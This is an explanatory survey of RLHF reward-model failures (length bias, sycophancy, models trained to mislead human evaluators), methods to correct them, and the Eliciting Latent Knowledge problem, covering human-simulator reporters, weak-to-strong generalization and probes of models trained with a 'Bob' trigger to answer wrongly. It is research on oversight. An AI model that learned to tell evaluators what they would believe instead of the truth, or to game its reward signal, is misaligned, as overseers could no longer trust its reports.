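A reward model may score long answers higher because it has learned people's real preference for the longer of two equally good answers. Alternatively, people may not care about length, and the reward model may have exaggerated a correlation. Thorough answers tend to be long, so a reward model that measures thoroughness badly will use length as a proxy for it.

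A researcher can test whether a reward model's preference for longer answers comes from people by showing people pairs of answers that differ only in length. If people pick the longer answer 60% of the time and the model predicts 60%, the model has learned their preference. If people pick it 50% of the time and the model still predicts 60%, the model has added a preference that people don't have. A model can also learn a real preference and exaggerate it.

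If a reward model exaggerates people's preference for longer answers, a more accurate model would fix the problem. Held-out human choices can expose the exaggeration if they include enough pairs in which the longer answer is worse. A preference the model has copied accurately causes no errors on those choices, and removing it would make the score worse, just as repairing the asthma rule did.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models with people on five features: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The researchers rewrote answers to vary these features and collected three human judgements for each example. The reward models were skewed towards the features and matched human preferences poorly. This is evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences for length and agreement with the user, although the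 researchers acknowledge that the human judgements may be noisy and the rewrites may not cover all the ways these features appear in practice.

It is less clear whether people favour the same features themselves. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were long, assertive or sycophantic. But people can approve a long answer without liking length, for example because they missed a mistake late in the text. A real preference for agreement seems more likely, since users who are wrong often can't tell that an answer agreeing with them is wrong too, but neither paper settles the question.

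Reward models don't always favour longer answers. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary reward models gave lower scores to longer solutions to maths problems. However, the researchers averaged scores across different problems, and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't make those scores comparable. Harder problems probably need longer solutions, so the pattern may partly reflect their difficulty.

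A reward model that disagrees with people isn't always wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a public set of 160,800 human choices and an open-source reward model trained on it. In 26% of the pairs, the reward model gave the higher score to the answer that the person had rejected. The researchers compared the reward model with a version from before it was trained on these choices, and asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer was more helpful or harmless.

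| Did the reward model match the human choice? | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after training | 48% | 86% |
| Only after training | 26% | 74% |
| Only before training | 8% | 47% |
| Neither | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with the person's label when the reward model never matched it. Many of those labels may be ambiguous or careless, but the two language models could also share a bias, so the table can't show whether the person's labels or the models' were right.

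Revel and colleagues also estimated how many points each feature adds to a score when the others stay the same. Training on the human choices raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. So the reward model's tendency to reward eloquence came at least partly from its earlier training. That training included other human judgements, so the model may still have learned this tendency from people.

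### More approval without more correct answers

If a chatbot learned tricks that worked only on the reward model, people would notice the bad answers. Wen and colleagues tested whether training can also make wrong answers more convincing to people.

In one task, a small language model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments, and once with a general-purpose reward model fitted to choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the other task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. This imitated the human evaluators, who mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

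The researchers then hired 35 people for the reading task and 10 students with programming experience. Each person had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program, without knowing whether it came from the model before or after training. They earned more for correct judgements. Each task had 250 questions, and the researchers knew the right answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong human judgements | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
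| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, people judged its answers less accurately than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before, using the full three minutes in both cases and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

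The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. In the programming task, the programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. The reward in that task correlated with human judgements at 0.59, while actual correctness correlated with them at only 0.49. The researchers had trained the model on a signal closer to the labellers' judgements than to correctness.

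In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code behind these results and argue that major bugs may explain much of the effect. The training program cut the passages so short that the model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models were not given the passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems and used a newer model with the general reward model, correctness rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two experiments.

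The original team replied that people in a hurry can't check a long passage either. This is a reasonable defence of limiting what the reward model sees, but it doesn't explain why the model writing the answers should also lack the passage. A model that can't find the right answer can gain approval only by sounding right. The reading results therefore seem to show what happens when a model can't make its answers more accurate, which is not the usual situation in RLHF. The programming result is less affected because most of the problem descriptions fitted within the limit.

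### Training reward models to ignore irrelevant cues

Researchers have tried to remove unwanted cues without listing them in advance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents one such method, Crome. A language model first lists the qualities that matter in an answer, such as accuracy and relevance, which are called "causal rubrics". The model then rewrites answers to improve or damage one quality at a time, and the better version becomes the preferred answer in a new training pair.

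For a tied pair, in which neither answer addresses the question, let d be the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The loss is

−½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)],

which is smallest when d is zero, so the reward model learns to score the two answers equally.

Crome raised the average accuracy of a Bradley–Terry reward model based on Gemma-2-9B, a small language model from Google, from 79.1% to 85.5% on RewardBench, a standard benchmark. An earlier method, RRM, reached 83.5%. Most of Crome's advantage over RRM came from questions about safety, and it was about three points worse than RRM on difficult chat questions. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text.

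The researchers also used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers to each question. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick 44.8% of the time and an ordinary reward model's pick 21.9% of the time, and called the rest ties. But one language model produced the rewrites and another judged the results, so Crome may have replaced some human preferences with those of language models.

Yang and colleagues change the reward model itself with CausalRM, a method that splits the model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. Only the first part, meant to contain the qualities that matter, contributes to the score, and a penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second predictor learns to predict the human choice from the other part, while the rest of the network learns to make those predictions fail. The two parts together must still be enough to reconstruct the original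 representation, so the network can't just discard information.

In one test, researchers planted a cue in a public set of human choices about chatbot answers. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. If they added the phrase independently to each answer, it would appear only in the chosen answer in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. When exactly one answer had the phrase, that answer would therefore be the chosen one 94% of the time. These odds of 16 to 1 correspond to a score lead of 2.8 points (ln 16).

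In the test pairs, 30% of chosen and 30% of rejected answers contained the planted phrase, so it could not help predict the human choice. The table gives each reward model's accuracy at predicting that choice, and the change from the same kind of model trained without the phrase. The last two columns are averages over four other datasets.

| Reward model | Accuracy, same dataset | Change | Accuracy, other datasets | Change |
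| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 59.2% | −11.4 points | 53.9% | −5.8 points |
| GoalRM | 62.2% | −8.9 points | 56.9% | −3.8 points |
| InfoRM | 66.8% | −4.0 points | 57.3% | −2.5 points |
| CausalRM | 70.6% | −1.7 points | 61.2% | −1.1 points |

Exactly one answer has the phrase in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the test pairs. A model that judged these pairs by the phrase alone would get half of them right. If it got 70.6% of the other pairs right (the standard model's accuracy without the planted phrase), its total accuracy would be roughly 62%. The standard model scored lower than that, so it seems to have relied on the phrase almost completely.

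CausalRM clearly did better, but it isn't obvious why. The phrase predicted the labels in the training data, and nothing in the method marks it as irrelevant. Removing predictive information from the second part could even move the phrase into the part that determines the score. The phrase is also a stock opening rather than real flattery, which comes in many forms and may be harder to separate from a friendly, useful answer.

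Without planted cues, the improvements were smaller. CausalRM predicted 72.3% of human choices about chatbot answers, compared with 71.1% for the next best method. Language models trained with it solved 74.0% of maths problems from the original sources, compared with 72.5% for the next best and 67.8% for a standard reward model.

### Removing one cue can strengthen another

Many other methods target a single cue, usually length. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can shift optimization pressure to correlated cues, an effect they call "reward bias substitution".

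An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if the correction works exactly as planned. Half of a chatbot's answers are long and half are confident, but the long ones are usually cautious, because caveats take up space. Of all its answers, 40% are long and cautious, 40% short and confident, 10% long and confident, and 10% short and cautious. The reward model gives one point for length and one for confidence. With β = 1, the formula for the ideal result of training gives these shares:

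| Chatbot | Long answers | Confident answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 50% |
| Trained with both points | 61% | 61% |
| Trained without the point for length | 36% | 73% |

The reward for length had favored cautious answers. Removing it left nothing to offset the reward for confidence, which had not changed. If length and confidence had been unrelated in the original chatbot, 73% of answers would have been confident with or without the correction.

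Lamparth and colleagues observed something similar in a real language model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted points for each word fragment (token) in an answer, using three strengths of penalty, including zero, and four training runs for each. From no penalty to the strongest:

- The average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens.
- The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84.
- The area under the curve for telling its right answers from its wrong ones by its confidence fell from 0.72 to 0.65.
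- Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The runs without a penalty kept the original model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused confidence to rise and accuracy to fall in the other runs. It is less certain that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy, since shorter answers could also have lowered accuracy by leaving out useful reasoning.

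Agreement with the user did not change significantly in this experiment, though it could in others. The researchers examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people who had described a personal conflict online and been judged in the wrong by other readers. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't, so a reward for brevity might favour agreement.

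A test on a fixed set of answers can't detect substitution. In the invented example, such a test would show that the point for length was gone and the point for confidence was unchanged, whichever chatbot the developer trained next. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that, with the same reward model, correction and test data, the correction can succeed, shift the problem to another cue or do harm in some other way, depending only on the original chatbot. This is true even if the developer knows the true quality of every test answer.

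The solution is to train the chatbot, then measure its new answers for quality and several other cues, although this check covers only the cues someone thought to measure. The researchers found no report of all these measurements for any of the 30 published methods they surveyed. Twelve methods measurably improved the trained model's answers, but their evaluations did not track enough other cues. Five made answers worse in at least one setting.

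Crome and CausalRM don't target one named cue, so the argument about substitution applies to them less directly, but the point about testing still applies. Accuracy on RewardBench can't show which habits a chatbot will learn, and a test in which GPT-4 picks the better answer won't reveal habits that GPT-4 also favors.

### Getting new judgements during training

A developer can also ask for new judgements once the chatbot starts to exploit the reward model. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a chatbot against a cheap reward model until an expert's ratings of the chatbot's answers start to fall. They then collect written feedback from the expert on the latest answers, update the reward model and resume training.

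The researchers tested this on writing short stories and planning AI safety experiments, using a stronger language model in place of the human expert. They treated training directly on the expert's ratings of every answer as the best achievable result, and measured how much of the improvement from that training each method recovered.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
| --- | --- | --- |
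| Cheap reward model, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Feedback added to the reward model's instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert ratings | about 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Reward model retrained on feedback | about 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

Retraining worked much better than changing the instructions. For experiment plans, changing the instructions was no better than leaving the reward model alone. In the retraining runs, however, the updates came at fixed intervals, not when the expert's ratings fell. The written comments were also important, because a reward model trained only on the expert's numerical scores for the stories became misleading within 200 training steps after every update.

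This approach addresses the main weakness Lamparth and colleagues identify, because the new labels are for the chatbot's current answers. If the chatbot has started to add pointless caveats and the expert dislikes them, the next reward model can learn that. New judgements should therefore correct an exaggeration, but they won't correct a preference copied from the expert, since an expert who likes flattery will go on rewarding it. The experiments can't measure this problem, because the expert's rating serves as the ground truth. They also used only one or two runs per method.

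### When is approval the target?

If people really do prefer longer answers, it isn't obvious that a chatbot should ignore them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that a labeller's judgement can have:

- **Extension.** Labellers stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. If the developers disagree with a label, they can overrule it.
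- **Evidence.** Labellers help to establish something that doesn't depend on their own say-so, such as whether an answer is true or what a community finds offensive.
- **Authority.** Labellers have some right to decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences, and they tended to reject labellers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Rejecting labellers for disagreeing would make no sense if they were supposed to represent the public. Coyne argues that the job alone gives a single labeller no authority. A group might have authority if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developers agree to be bound by its choices.

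The right role depends on the question:

| Question | Role that Coyne recommends |
| --- | --- |
| Should the tone be excited or neutral? | Extension, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |
| Should the model take a position on a political controversy? | Authority |
| Is it offensive to repeat a word from a song? | Evidence of the community's standards |
| Is this dose of a medicine correct? | Evidence of a fact |

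The role also affects what to do when labellers disagree. If six out of ten think a dose is correct, the other four are probably mistaken, and a majority vote is reasonable. But a majority vote on whether a word is offensive would discard the useful result, which is that 60% of labellers find it offensive. RLHF can easily lose this information. In the example with compliments, a 60 to 40 preference led to a chatbot that opened 99% of its answers with a compliment. Even if approval were the target, that would be a poor result for people who dislike compliments.

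Coyne leaves open whether confusion between these roles helps to explain sycophancy, but it probably does in part. When a labeller only chooses the better of two answers, the choice combines a reaction to tone with a judgement about accuracy. The reward model combines both in a single score, so a compliment in a chatbot's answer can offset a mistake.

Coyne recommends separate questions and separate training data for different qualities. A friendly tone could then improve an answer's rating for tone without counting as evidence that the answer is true. A developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each quality, which Coyne acknowledges is the same kind of question.

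Asking people about accuracy separately won't stop them from misjudging it. Wen and colleagues hired evaluators to judge only whether answers were correct, and the evaluators still accepted many wrong ones.

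## Reporting what is true or what a person would believe

When evaluators accept a wrong answer, it is often because the evidence they see doesn't show the mistake. A model trained on their judgements might learn only a few of their weaknesses, such as a liking for compliments. In the extreme case, it would learn to predict what a person looking at the evidence would believe, and report that whether or not it was true.

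*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines this extreme case. "Latent knowledge" means information that a system uses in its calculations but leaves out of its output. The problem is now called ELK.

### A diamond and a camera

Their example is a vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor receives footage from a camera in the vault and a planned sequence of actions for the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted videos and judge which ones look good. Another model learns to predict these judgements, and a search program picks the plan whose predicted video this model scores highest.

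Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people have to judge them by the video. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, the video looks the same as if the diamond were safe. But the predictor can only get that video right if something in its calculations represents the picture. Extra cameras would help, although a good enough search might find plans that fake the footage from those too.

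The developer therefore adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The obvious way to train the reporter is to use scenes simple enough that people are sure of the answers, and hope that it also answers correctly about scenes they can't judge.

### Two reporters that give the same answers

To explain how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each use a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for each variable that gives the probabilities of its values given the variables pointing to it. For example, "theft" and "picture in front of the camera" might both point to "the camera shows a diamond". Inference means fixing the observed variables and calculating the probabilities of the others.

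The two nets can have very different variables. The predictor's net might have a variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human's net might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

The developer wants the reporter to be a direct translator. It searches the predictor's points in space for the diamond, sets the human's variable to match, and answers from that. The reporter could instead be a human simulator. It takes only the planned actions and the video from the predictor, then does inference in the human's net to work out what a person would conclude from them.

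Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person expects a theft 10% of the time and thinks that 1% of thieves leave a convincing picture. If there is no theft, the camera always shows the diamond. After a video that shows the diamond, the person's probability of theft is

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.1%.

The human simulator will report that the diamond is almost certainly there. The direct translator will report that it is gone if the predictor's net makes it nearly certain that this plan leads to a theft and a picture. On the simple training scenes, where a person can see everything that matters, the two reporters give the same answers.

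### Which one does training favour?

If labellers make mistakes that the reporter can predict, the human simulator fits the labels better, just as copying the worker who objected to swearing did. Suppose labellers miss 100 thefts in the training scenes. If the human simulator gives their wrong answer a probability of 99% and the direct translator gives it 1%, each mistake favours the simulator by log₂(99) ≈ 6.6 bits, or about 660 bits in total. Training can still select the translator, but only if it has some other advantage, such as simplicity, worth more than 660 bits.

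If labellers never make a mistake, the two reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't distinguish them. This is the same kind of tie as the one between the wolf-like dog and the snow. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't distinguish them either, because people could judge the held-out scenes too.

Christiano and colleagues concentrate on the case where reporting what is true and reporting what a person would believe fit the training labels equally well. They expect that careful labelling could remove the mistakes from the training set, and that a method that reliably finds the direct translator when there are no mistakes would probably tolerate a few. That seems reasonable if mistakes are rare, but a common mistake in a large dataset could outweigh almost any preference for the direct translator.

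### Can better labels break the tie?

Christiano and colleagues test each idea as a game between a "builder", who proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for a situation in which that method would produce a human simulator. The situation has to be possible but needn't be likely.

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the observer. A human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the observer, and then labels what happened. The camera might have 100 software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies the observer's conclusion will therefore get the label wrong.

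A reporter could instead simulate a person who checks all 100. This reporter would match the operator's labels as well as the direct translator does, because the operator's tricks all use ideas that people have. But it would miss a plan that relied on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The developer could use AI assistants to teach people those facts. Christiano and colleagues assume, generously, that the assistants are honest and explain things as well as they can. But training by gradient descent (the usual method of making small adjustments to reduce the loss) might find a useful pattern with much less compute than any process of experiment and explanation that people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less compute to train than a system that can also explain why each one folds as it does. If the developer lacks the resources to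 explain everything the predictor has learned, a reporter could simulate the best-informed humans those resources allow and still miss what those humans don't understand.

A third proposal uses imitative generalisation instead of the explanations. People adopt whatever changes to their world model give the best predictions. If the search for these changes is as efficient as gradient descent, people should end up with a model as good as the predictor's. However, the best model may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber", or it may keep the names and change what they refer to. People could then predict the video very accurately without being able to say whether the diamond was in the room.

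Christiano and colleagues call matching an AI's concepts to ours "ontology identification". The AI's concepts might be lower-level than ours, such as atoms instead of solid objects, or higher-level, such as principles of sociology that never mention individual people. They worry most about messy mismatches that are neither lower-level nor higher-level, such as the many calculations inside current language models that nobody can interpret.

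ARC's contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, says that better data alone probably can't solve the problem. If so, training would have to depend on how the reporter works as well as on what it answers.

### Penalties on the way the reporter works

A penalty on complexity may favor a direct translator over a human simulator when the predictor is small, but it favors the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator needs a description of the whole human net, which has a fixed size. The translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms, but these definitions can get longer as the predictor gets more complicated. For example, counting the people in a room is easy from a list of solid objects, harder from a list of molecules, and harder still from the values of physical fields.

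A penalty on computation time has a better chance of favoring the direct translator. The human simulator has to do inference in the human net, whereas the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This advantage might grow as the predictor grows, but it disappears if inference in the human net is easy on the training scenes, since the translator may have to combine a huge number of the predictor's variables to answer one question. Adding arbitrarily hard puzzles to the scenes wouldn't necessarily help, because neither reporter could solve some of them, such as decrypting a message.

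The developer could also penalise the reporter for using variables that the predictor computes late. The human simulator needs the video, which is computed last, whereas the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed whether the diamond is stolen. The penalty fails if a thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, and only later either steals the diamond or doesn't. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, its calculations settle what a person will believe, but not yet what will happen to the diamond. The penalty would then favour a reporter that answers "it's still there" before the predictor has computed whether that is true.

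A developer could also penalise reporters that work with many predictors. A direct translator is made for one predictor. It might depend on that predictor's 38th and 187th variables, for example, and would produce nonsense if someone swapped in a predictor that made the same videos from different variables. A human simulator would work with either, so the penalty would apply to it. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking a few of the predictor's variables and giving nonsensical answers if they weren't as expected. It would have to store a description of the predictor, which adds little complexity if the predictor is a short set of physical laws applied to an enormous number of atoms. Such a predictor is also large enough to make the penalty on complexity fail.

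Christiano and colleagues were most hopeful about penalizing computation time, especially combined with checks that the reporter's answers are consistent across many scenes. They also saw promise in penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a solution exists for even the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

The contest in early 2022 produced 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that 32 of them won prizes, but it also gives a counterexample for each main family of proposals. One idea was to penalise a reporter for changing its answer abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, a thief might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. Between the last two attempts, the direct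 translator's answer hardly changes, while the human simulator's switches from "stolen" to "safe". But the penalty requires a way to measure how much the world has changed, and the predictor's variables may not provide one. If the predictor stores facts as sentences, for example, adding the word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but makes it describe a very different world.

### How likely is the worst case?

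These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. ARC says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A system would defeat all of the proposals at once only if translating its concepts into human ones took a lot of computation, simulating human reasoning on the training scenes took little, and the system contained plans that fool people without resembling any plan they could detect. Nobody has shown that a real system meets all of these conditions.

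Christiano and colleagues reply that a method tested only on today's systems might stop working soon after AI overtakes people, leaving little time to find another. They also argue that real systems are messier than Bayes nets, which probably makes honest reporting harder to train. These are good reasons to look for a method that works in the worst case, but they give little evidence about what ordinary training will produce.

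A more direct objection is that reporting the truth may be a simpler rule than reporting what a person would believe. A pretrained model that already represents whether the diamond is there could learn to report it with only a small adjustment, whereas simulating a person's beliefs might take many steps. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that translation is the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

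Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, accept part of this argument. They think a strong model may correct labelling errors that would be complicated to learn, but not errors that follow a simple pattern explaining many labels, such as "agree with the user". Language models are also trained on so much human writing that predicting what a person would say may be no harder for them than working out what is true.

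### Strong students with weak teachers

Researchers can test part of this by replacing the human labeller with a weaker model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on correct answers, had them label new examples, and trained much larger models on those labels. The larger models could learn to imitate the smaller ones, or they could infer the task from the labels and do it better than the smaller ones.

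They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (score of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70%, and the student would have scored 80% if trained on correct labels, the student has recovered half the gap. The students came from the same family as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

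| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | Most successful change to training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with the weakest teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence: about 25% → nearly 80% for the weakest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, sometimes above 40% when the two models were similar in size | Using models of intermediate size as a chain of teachers |
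| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10% | Extra training on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The change that worked best on language questions was adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher's. On some tasks, this had no effect or made results worse.

Students usually beat their teachers, so they weren't simply imitating them, but they did copy some mistakes. Suppose a teacher answers 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it on 70. A student that agrees on 85 must have copied at least 15 of the teacher's 30 mistakes, yet it could still get 85 questions right. Burns and colleagues consistently found this kind of high agreement after ordinary training.

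Burns and colleagues also found that students learned more of the teacher's mistakes as training went on. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the examples once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on language questions and about 5 on human preferences. This fits the idea that the truth is easier to learn than the teacher's mistakes. However, a developer needs correct labels to know when to stop, and Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited training data, students would imitate the teacher perfectly.

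Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes. This is encouraging, but the students had been trained to predict people, not specifically small language models. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may imitate human mistakes much more easily. The results for human preferences are also harder to interpret because the "correct" labels were themselves human choices, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have learned what people approve of.

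### Why do students beat their teachers?

Later work suggests several reasons why a student model can outperform its weaker teacher, and not all of them would help against a human simulator. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups earlier explanations into three kinds: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalises complicated rules more heavily or differently, or its training stops before it learns all the teacher's mistakes.

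Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove for simple models that a student can make up for a teacher whose training penalised large weights too little. Such a teacher fits some of the noise in its data, which the student smooths out. Smoothing wouldn't correct the errors of a labeller who is consistently fooled by a picture in front of the camera. In another of their models, the student learns easy features from the teacher and gets harder ones from its own pretraining. This is closer to what solving the ELK problem requires.

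The two models may also have different knowledge. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student that scores 60% can learn from a teacher that scores 70% and end up at 75%. That makes sense if each can answer questions that the other gets wrong, so the paper studies how similar the two models' mistakes are. The theory in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports the warning about long training. It finds that the teacher's quality limits the student and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

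### Finding the truth inside a model that answers wrongly

Even if a model gives the answer that a person would believe, a developer might be able to read the correct answer from its internal activity. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tests this with probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The language models it tests were deliberately trained to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt.

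The best probe recovered 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is good evidence that a model can still represent the correct answer when its output is wrong. But these models also had to answer truthfully when Bob was absent, so calculating the correct answer remained useful. It might not be useful for a reporter trained only on human beliefs, although the predictor would still need the facts to predict the video correctly.

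Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it both by examining the model's internal activity and by using only its outputs. The success of the output-only methods suggests that the secret was fairly easy to find. Recovering a word also requires no translation between different sets of concepts.

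Other methods try to do without human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a task where human labellers were right about 60% of the time, the method reached 80% accuracy, as good as training on the correct labels. It couldn't recover the researchers' secret preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because nothing the model had learned about good poems pointed to that preference.

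Truth might not be the most prominent pattern in the model either. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods, along with training on easy questions and hoping the result carries over to hard ones. In one test, they gave a language model a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem and told it that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. In other versions, the chosen solution had extra punctuation or a different tense.

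A method that looks for the most prominent feature can easily find someone's opinion instead of the truth. The methods did worse when the added feature was prominent enough, and the character's agreement was the most prominent of the three. Given a set of political statements, most methods sorted them by political leaning even when the model was asked whether they were true. No method was reliable across all the tests, and combining methods helped only partly. Most of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and larger models may represent truth more prominently.

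### Telling the model who is judging

Harris and colleagues try to use the labeller's weaknesses rather than hoping the model will ignore them. Each training prompt includes a description of the labeller, and when the model is used, the prompt describes a better labeller than any described in training.

In the clearest experiment, a small model had to classify a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem as correct or incorrect. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Approving one earned s points, where s measured how easily the evaluator was swayed and varied between 0.5 and 1.5. If those values are evenly spread, their average is 1, so for a model without access to s, the average reward favors neither approving nor rejecting a wrong answer, much like the error-free labels in the vault example.

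A model that knows s can do better by rejecting wrong answers when s is below 1 and approving them when it is above 1. Harris and colleagues then told the model that s was 0, a value outside the training range, and it approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with descriptions in random order. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without descriptions. These figures are averages over nine runs that differed widely. In six runs the model learned to use the description, and in the other three it stayed as agreeable as before.

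The method also reduced bias in a second experiment, on political writing. A model trained on articles labelled with their political slant was even-handed 64.8% of the time when asked to be unbiased, up from 49.8% without the labels. The original model scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the bias that the articles introduced. In both experiments the researchers knew exactly how each evaluator was biased, but with real labellers somebody would have to find that out.

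### Modelling what the labeller believes

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose a mathematical version of this idea. They start from an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes the hand only looked as if it had grasped the ball, because it was between the ball and the camera. Ordinary training rewards the hand for hovering there. But if the developer knew that the person believed the hand had grasped the ball, the same reward would be evidence that the person wanted it to grasp the ball.

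Lang and Forré describe what happened by a list of features. Let λₖ be how far feature k was really present, εₖ how far the labeller believes it was present, and rₖ how much the labeller values it. Then

true value = Σ λₖrₖ

labeller's score = Σ εₖrₖ.

The developer knows the labeller's beliefs and scores, and solves the second equation for the labeller's values. Putting these values into the first equation gives the score the labeller would have given with correct beliefs.

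For example, suppose the only features are "ball grasped" and "arm damaged", and the labeller gives 10 points to a video of the hovering hand, believing it shows a grasp without damage. A grasp is then worth 10, and hovering is actually worth 0. If the labeller gives 3 points to a grasp that visibly damages the arm, the damage is worth −7. The developer can work out that a grasp with hidden damage is worth 3, even though the labeller would give a video of it 10.

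Without a video of visible damage, any value for damage would fit the scores, however many videos of undamaged arms were added. Lang and Forré call what the scores leave undetermined the "ambiguity". It disappears if the labeller's beliefs about the available videos vary enough to determine the value of every combination of features that can occur.

The method assumes that people's values are a weighted sum of features, that they score outcomes by applying those weights to what they believe happened, and that the developer knows those beliefs. It also requires knowing what really happened in terms of the labeller's own concepts, which is the translation sought in the ELK problem. A human simulator would help estimate the labeller's beliefs, as long as it was separate from the part that reports what happened.

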